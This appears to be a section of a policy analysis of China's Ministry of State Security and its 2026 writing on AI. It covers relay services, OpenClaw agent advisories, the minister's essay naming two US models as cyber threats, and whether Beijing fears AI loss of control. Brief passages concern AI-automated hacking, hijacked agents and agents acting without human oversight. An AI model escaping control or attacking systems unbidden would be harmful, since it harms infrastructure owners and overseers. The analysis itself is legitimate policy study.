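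The ministry's warning about relay services named no American company, but readers of the South China Morning Post could easily have thought it was meant to push developers away from American models. The newspaper's report, *China warns of security risks in relay services for foreign AI models* (Jiang, 2026), put the foreign models in the headline. It also gave the useful background that more and more Chinese developers use relays to reach Claude and OpenAI's GPT models, neither of which officially supports users in mainland China. The ministry described relays as a way to reach both Chinese and foreign models. It listed getting around restrictions last among their four attractions, after convenience, low prices and easy payment, and said relays filled a gap in the market.

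The ministry's advice to users is better evidence than the headline. It told them to choose platforms with official connections and proper authorisation. Anyone who follows this strictly has to give up Claude and GPT, because mainland China has no authorised route to them. But the ministry also explained how to use a relay more safely, by removing sensitive details first, changing keys regularly, switching off data sharing, and stopping if strange charges appear. This suggests that it did not want people to quit using relays. It did not recommend Chinese models either. It mentioned the 12339 hotline only at the end, asking users to call if they suspected that someone was using a relay to steal state secrets.

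The data risk therefore explains the post better than a campaign against American models does, although a cautious employee of a state company would probably cancel their subscription after reading it. The ministry's objection to unapproved data transfers abroad also serves state control, because it applies to almost any use of an American model through a relay, even if the operator is honest.

A reply to Washington is harder to find. On 23 April the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had accused actors, most of them Chinese, of extracting American AI models on an industrial scale, as Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) reported. Developers can use conversations with an American model to imitate it, so relays that sell records of them to Chinese developers could be part of what Kratsios was complaining about.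 The ministry mentioned the sales only as a breach of users' privacy.

MLex's *China turns AI scrutiny to gateways connecting users to models* (2026) took the post as a sign that Beijing was extending its scrutiny from AI developers to the services that connect users to their models. The ministry linked its advice to the CAC's campaign, which gives this reading some support. But it announced no new rule for relays, and it conceded that regulators also needed users to protect themselves.

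### Who warned about OpenClaw

OpenClaw is an open-source AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on a user's computer instead of only answering questions. It spread quickly in early 2026, and its Chinese users call it "the lobster". An agent with broad permissions raises the problem of losing control more directly than a poisoned shopping recommendation does.

The detailed Chinese warnings came from technical bodies. ThaiCERT's *Warning for OpenClaw Users* (2026) relays an advisory from China's national cyber-emergency centre about weak default settings that could let attackers take over the agent. The centre and an industry association then published safety guidelines on 22 March (Cui, *Guidelines released to curb OpenClaw security risks*, 2026). Huanqiu's *极易成为网络攻击重点目标 “养龙虾”要警惕这五类安全风险* ("Raising lobsters: five security risks") reports that another government centre counted about 23,000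 active OpenClaw installations in China and found malicious code in 336 of 3,016 add-ons.

The MSS does not appear in any of these accounts. It may have posted about OpenClaw in posts they don't cover, so its absence proves little, but other agencies clearly had the technical lead. Those agencies also treated the agent as insecure software that an outsider might hijack, which is a real danger but a different one from an agent that goes wrong by itself.

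### Xi's darker tone

Xi's speech to the country's scientists on 8 July was mostly upbeat, but Trivium China's *Xi Jinping grows wary of AI risks* (2026) highlighted his description of AI as an "increasingly apparent double-edged sword." Trivium thought his tone had moved from "might go wrong" to "is going wrong." The phrase is weak evidence for that, because "double-edged sword" is a cliché and only "increasingly apparent" suggests a change.

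If Trivium is right, the ministry wrote about AI harms in the present tense before Xi did. It had done so since at least July 2025, and Xinhua reissued the ministry's warning about poisoned data two days before Xi's speech. But this doesn't show that the ministry influenced him. Describing threats is a security agency's job, and nothing connects its posts to Xi's wording. Xi had also told the Politburo in January that China must guard against the risks of new industries while letting them grow.

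On particular subjects, the ministry mostly followed broadcasters and regulators. CCTV exposed the trade in AI answers before the ministry wrote about it, and the CAC's campaign was under way before the relay warning. The ministry added a national security angle to problems they had already identified. The best candidate for an exception is Chen's military passage in *Qiushi*, which concerned what other countries could do with AI. He did not publish his fuller essay on AI until September, two months after Xi's speech.

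## From September 2026: the minister's essay on AI and the dispute over its meaning

Chen's fuller essay on AI came out on 13 September 2026 in *China Cyberspace* (also translated as *China Internet and Information*), the CAC journal where he had written about cybersecurity in 2023. It was almost entirely about AI, which his earlier essays had treated as one topic among many. Foreign newsrooms reported on it within a day but emphasized different parts. The headline of Business Standard's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026), written for Indian readers, emphasized the minister's worry about order at home. *China's spy chief names two US AI models as a cyber threat* (Stan, 2026), published the same day for technology readers, focused on his worry about American software.

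### Praise for AI, then six risks

Chen starts by promoting AI. In the opening, which Cowhig (2026) translates in *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security*, he calls AI the main arena of global technological competition and sets out eight themes from Xi's statements. In Chen's summary, AI is a strategic industry whose advances spill over into other fields. China should mobilise resources nationwide and rely on its own technology, with innovation as the driving force and security as the "baseline requirement". AI should also improve education and health care. The Chinese business magazine Caixin (2026) gave its report a headline about AI governance and printed Chen's opening paragraph, which quotes Xi on keeping the initiative in both developing and governing AI.

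Chen then lists the risks of AI and describes each with a sweeping adverb. He writes that AI affects political security "systemically", upgrades cyberattacks "disruptively" and changes warfare "fundamentally". The financial site JRJ (2026) carried the list in Chinese for its stock-market readers, with the number of risks in the headline.

| Risk, in Chen's order | Chen's argument | Earlier versions |
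|---|---|---|
| Political security | Hostile forces and "people with ulterior motives" use deepfakes, AI text and fake accounts to mass-produce political rumours cheaply | Rumours and "cognitive warfare" in the 2023 essay; deepfakes in July 2025 |
| Cyberattack and defence | AI finds software flaws and writes malicious code faster, which endangers critical infrastructure | Infrastructure in the 2023 essay; AI-assisted hacking in November 2023 |
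| Spying and leaks | Foreign agencies use AI to gather and sort data; careless Chinese users put sensitive material into foreign AI products | October 2024 post; June 2026 post on relays |
| Unequal development | Leading countries cite national security to restrict technology, monopolise standards and build closed systems | September 2025 essay |
| Social governance | Opaque algorithms and poisoned data may amplify bias, automated decisions blur responsibility, and the law lags behind | Poisoned data in August 2025 and April 2026 |
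| Warfare | The side with better algorithms sees, judges and strikes more precisely | April 2026 essay |

Much of this repeats earlier material. Chen says that China was using more than 140 trillion tokens a day as of June, the same threshold the ministry had given for March. He lists five military uses of AI in the Iran war, almost the same five as in April. The complaint about unequal development follows a speech Xi gave on 17 July at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. According to Xinhua (2026), Xi called on countries to oppose both stretching the concept of national security in AI and putting one country's security above that of others.

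The new material is more specific. Chen names two American models and mentions OpenClaw, the "lobster" agent that technical agencies had warned about in the spring. He complains that outsiders can take remote control of OpenClaw and that it leaks users' information. The agencies had made the same complaints, so the ministry seems to have adopted their analysis without adding to it.

The passage on social governance is also unusual for an MSS text because it mentions no foreign actors. Opaque systems and unclear responsibility are problems that a Chinese model could cause in a Chinese city without an attack. This passage is the essay's most direct evidence of concern about AI itself, although Chen gives no example and most foreign reports skipped the passage or mentioned it only briefly.

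### Remedies that would not slow AI down

According to China Daily's summary, Chen calls for closer coordination among government departments and stronger security reviews. He wants a supervision platform that monitors AI risks and gives early warning, and laws that specifically cover AI research, development, application and oversight. He also asks for more work on the basic principles of AI and on computing chips and software.

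None of these measures would slow the progress of Chinese AI, and the last would speed it up. Cowhig concludes the same from China's wider plans, writing that despite its concerns the country "plans to advance on all AI fronts." The evidence is the AI Plus initiative, a 2025 national strategy for spreading AI through science, industry, consumption, welfare and government, including policing and disaster response. If Chen's essay is a sign of alarm, the alarm most likely leads to more AI because Chen thinks China would be in greater danger without it. Most of the risks he lists come from someone else's use of AI, and a country can respond to those by improving its own.

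The supervision platform is harder to interpret. It could be a serious attempt to detect accidents and attacks early, a way for security officials to gain influence over an industry that other agencies regulate, or both. China Daily does not report which agency would run it.

### Why the two model names matter

The models are Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber. Chen names them in both Chinese and English and treats them as a sign of a new phase. In *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*, an article for the cybersecurity news site The Record, Martin (2026) translates Chen's description of that phase as "vulnerability industrialization, fully automated attack and defense, and AI versus AI."

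The passage makes technical sense. An intruder rarely gets far with a single flaw. One flaw might let them into a web server, a second might give them administrator's rights there, and stolen passwords might then open the next machine. Skilled people used to work out such a route by hand. Chen claims that AI can now find flaws in bulk, link the steps automatically and complete complicated break-ins, so attackers need less skill and money. Defenders can use the same ability to find and repair their own flaws first. But China's defenders have no authorised access to Claude or GPT, which gives a Chinese security official a practical reason to worry about these two models in particular.

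Western governments share this worry. Martin notes that the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned in June that the most advanced models could reshape hacking within months. Reports of software flaws had since reached record levels, but Martin adds that nobody had yet seen a matching rise in attacks. Stan and Martin both point out that Chen's essay cites no attack on China in which anyone used either model.

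No formula required Chen to name products, and by Liu's account he named no models when he warned about attacks on infrastructure in 2023. The names are so better evidence of his thinking than anything he says about ideology. They suggest that the ministry had followed American releases and concluded that something had changed. Chen's concern about AI is real, but it is limited to AI as a tool that works very well for whoever holds it.

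Martin also points out that Chen left out China's own hacking. Days before the essay, Anthropic had reported that a Chinese-speaking group, including two people it identified as undergraduates in Hunan, had used Claude to search for software flaws and found several unknown ones in a major security product. Earlier in the year, The Record had described leaked documents that appeared to show a Chinese state-backed platform for rehearsing attacks on the infrastructure of neighbouring countries. The omission is a fair criticism of Chen's candour, but it is little evidence of whether his warning is sincere, because no spy minister would discuss such operations in a magazine and Beijing routinely denies them. If anything, a ministry that hacks foreign networks is well placed to judge what the new tools can do.

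The names seem unlikely to be a message to Washington, because China Daily's English article, published three days later, leaves out both models. It keeps Chen's opposition to "hegemonism and technological barriers" and his accusation that "some countries and organizations" can carry out sophisticated attacks. A government that wanted Americans to notice the accusation would hardly have removed the names, its most noticeable part, from its own English version. Chen's criticism of closed systems and technology controls is more likely to be a message abroad. Martin connects it with Chen's description of AI as an "international public good" that should help poorer countries catch up, which presents China as the open alternative to the United States.

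### How far the political reading goes

Much of the essay's text supports readers who emphasise political control. Elmelund (2026), in *AI-panikken spreder sig* ("The AI panic is spreading"), relayed a New York Times report of 14 September to Danish readers and began with the danger to the Communist Party's hold on power. The News International's *China’s spy chief reveals growing fears over AI’s impact on communist party* (2026) contrasts Americans who fear that AI will surpass humans with a Chinese leadership that fears for its own authority. In France, Sacha Halter translated the essay for the journal Le Grand Continent. Halter's introduction, *La grande peur de Xi face à l’IA* (2026) ("Xi's great fear of AI"), concedes that Chen follows all the conventions of official language, but argues that the Party worries mainly about losing control of the political process.

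Bloomberg's report has a similar emphasis. What appears to be a translation of it on the Ukrainian site InternetUA (2026) describes the essay as one of the clearest accounts so far of how China assesses the dangers of AI, and says Beijing's greatest worry is that "hostile forces" will wage cognitive warfare. But Chen does not say which risk is the greatest. He lists political security first, as the security doctrine does on any subject. He lists war last, even though he says AI is changing it "fundamentally" and had singled it out for officials in April, which suggests that he did not order the risks by how much they worry him.

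Chen's wording supports the political reading better than his ranking does. He introduces the political risk by saying that more than 500 million people in China use AI products. That is an odd start to a warning about foreign propaganda, since a foreign agency can make a fake video whether or not anyone in China uses AI. The number is more relevant if Chen is also thinking about what Chinese people make with AI, and his phrase "people with ulterior motives" is broad enough to include them. He also objects to Chinese users putting sensitive material into foreign AI products. A ministry that wanted to supervise citizens' use of AI more closely would object to this, but so would one that was only worried about leaks.

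The rewrites make the political case look stronger than it is. Elmelund reports Chen as saying that China must take these powerful new tools seriously, recognise that there are many vulnerabilities and act faster. The News International includes among his arguments a deepfake in which Xi says something he never said. Neither appears in the six risks as JRJ published them. A minister is unlikely to speculate in an official journal about a forged Xi, and the line about acting faster sounds like an outside expert talking about China. Both probably began as someone else's commentary, which outlets attributed to Chen as they rewrote each other's reports.

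Halter also goes too far in writing that Chinese leaders, unlike American and European ones, have stayed discreet about the runaway development of AI. They have not called for a slowdown, but Xi said in his July speech that AI must always remain under human control and that measures against losing control of it needed timely improvement. A Xinhua article on the theme used Xi's image of AI as a fine horse that should run both fast and steadily.

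### A coincidence of dates

The essay came out a day after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development of the most advanced AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI backed the call the day the essay appeared. Elmelund's headline presents Chen as part of the same spreading panic. Bloomberg, in InternetUA's version of its report, noted the coincidence but saw no sign of coordination.

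Bloomberg's caution is justified, because a day is very little time to write and clear a minister's essay. The essay seems instead to have followed a regular schedule, like Chen's April articles for *Qiushi*. It came out the day before China's National Cybersecurity Week opened on 14 September, and his essays for the CAC in 2023 and 2025 also appeared in September. The date therefore can't show that American warnings had frightened the ministry, although the model names show that the ministry had noticed American products.

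Amodei and Chen also propose different remedies. Amodei's plan, as Elmelund summarises it, includes independent overseers inside leading AI companies, agreed limits on development and international cooperation on risk. Chen shares the interest in oversight and also wants international rules, but China Daily's summary of his remedies includes no limit on how capable AI may become.

### What AFP's experts were discussing

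A week after the essay, AFP's *AI 'warning shots' focus Beijing on national security risks* (2026) argued that the hacking ability of the best models was changing how Beijing saw the dangers of AI. As evidence, it cited Chen's warning and the news that a small team of programmers in California had used AI to build a "worm", a self-spreading program, which they said could compromise millions of WeChat accounts.

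AFP quotes three experts, but none of them comments on Chen's essay. Brian Tse, who runs the Beijing AI safety consultancy Concordia AI, describes Chinese policy in general. He says Beijing sees AI as something like electricity or the car, very useful and manageable through regulation, and "not a 'god-in-a-box'". But he also thinks AI has become a higher priority for Beijing because of sudden gains in ability, the automation of AI development and prominent incidents that served as "warning shots".

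Kevin Xu, who founded an American technology hedge fund, sees more similarities than differences between Chinese and American safety concerns, but says people in China don't argue about them in public. He thinks one of the government's biggest worries would be how AI agents acting without human oversight affect cybersecurity. This is the closest any of the three comes to Chen's text, which describes automated attacks at length. But Chen attributes those attacks to countries and organisations, and does not raise the possibility of an agent launching one that nobody ordered.

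Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University says that China and the United States are "developing a more realistic and shared understanding of these risks". He adds that China fears "security" may become a tool for holding back its technology. Chen makes the same complaint about unequal development. AFP published the interviews four days before Xi and Donald Trump were due to meet and expected the two leaders to face pressure to discuss AI. Trump had already responded to the American laboratories' call for a slowdown by saying that the United States was ahead of China and he wanted to keep it that way.

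These interviews give some support to the view that Chen's cyber passage reflects a wider concern in Beijing.

### Loss of control, in the next document

The Chinese term for loss of control, *shikong* (失控), does not appear in Chen's list of six risks. He comes closest when he says that automated decisions make it hard to determine who is responsible. He may well repeat Xi's words about human control when setting out Xi's ideas, as ministers are expected to do. Analysts would learn little from such a quotation, whereas Chen could choose his own examples for the list of risks.

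Chen could easily have included loss of control. On 1 September a CAC official, Wang Lihong, presented five kinds of AI security risk at a press conference for Cybersecurity Week, and the news site Jiemian (2026) listed loss of control among the keywords of its report. On 14 September, the day after Chen's essay, the CAC released a new version of its AI governance framework. Martin reports that it concentrates on autonomous agents and on AI in physical machines such as robots, and lists loss of control as a core risk. The framework is non-binding, though China already requires public AI services to pass a security review and register before launch.

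The framework supports the conclusion that the CAC and the experts who advise it fear losing control of AI, a risk they had already discussed in the September 2025 version. It doesn't show that security officials at the MSS share this fear, and their minister wrote about other dangers in the CAC's own journal that same week.

The omission also does not prove that Chen dismisses the risk. His ministry deals with enemies, and he may have left accidents to the agency responsible for them. His call for departments to coordinate fits that division of labour. The safest inference is that the ministry's role is to warn officials about people who misuse AI, while other parts of the state describe the risk of AI escaping human control.

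An official author treated the same subject differently in the *People's Daily* on 1 December. In *加快构建安全可控的人工智能发展体系* ("Speed up building a safe and controllable system for AI development"), Zhang Hongshi (2026) lists loss of control over AI systems, alongside malicious use, as a danger to public safety. Zhang, who heads the academy of social sciences in the southern region of Guangxi, wants developers to meet safety requirements at every stage of a model's life, from research to retirement. Zhang also calls for high-risk systems to have special monitoring, auditable records and a human backstop, and for countries to share information about risks and cooperate on safety testing and emergency response.

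Zhang builds the article around Xi's July speech, so its reference to loss of control may be as conventional as Chen's references to political security. But Zhang mentions neither political security nor hostile forces. The Party evidently does not require everyone who writes about AI risk to begin with them, which suggests that they appear in Chen's essay more because of his ministry's doctrine and duties than because of a general rule for writing about AI.
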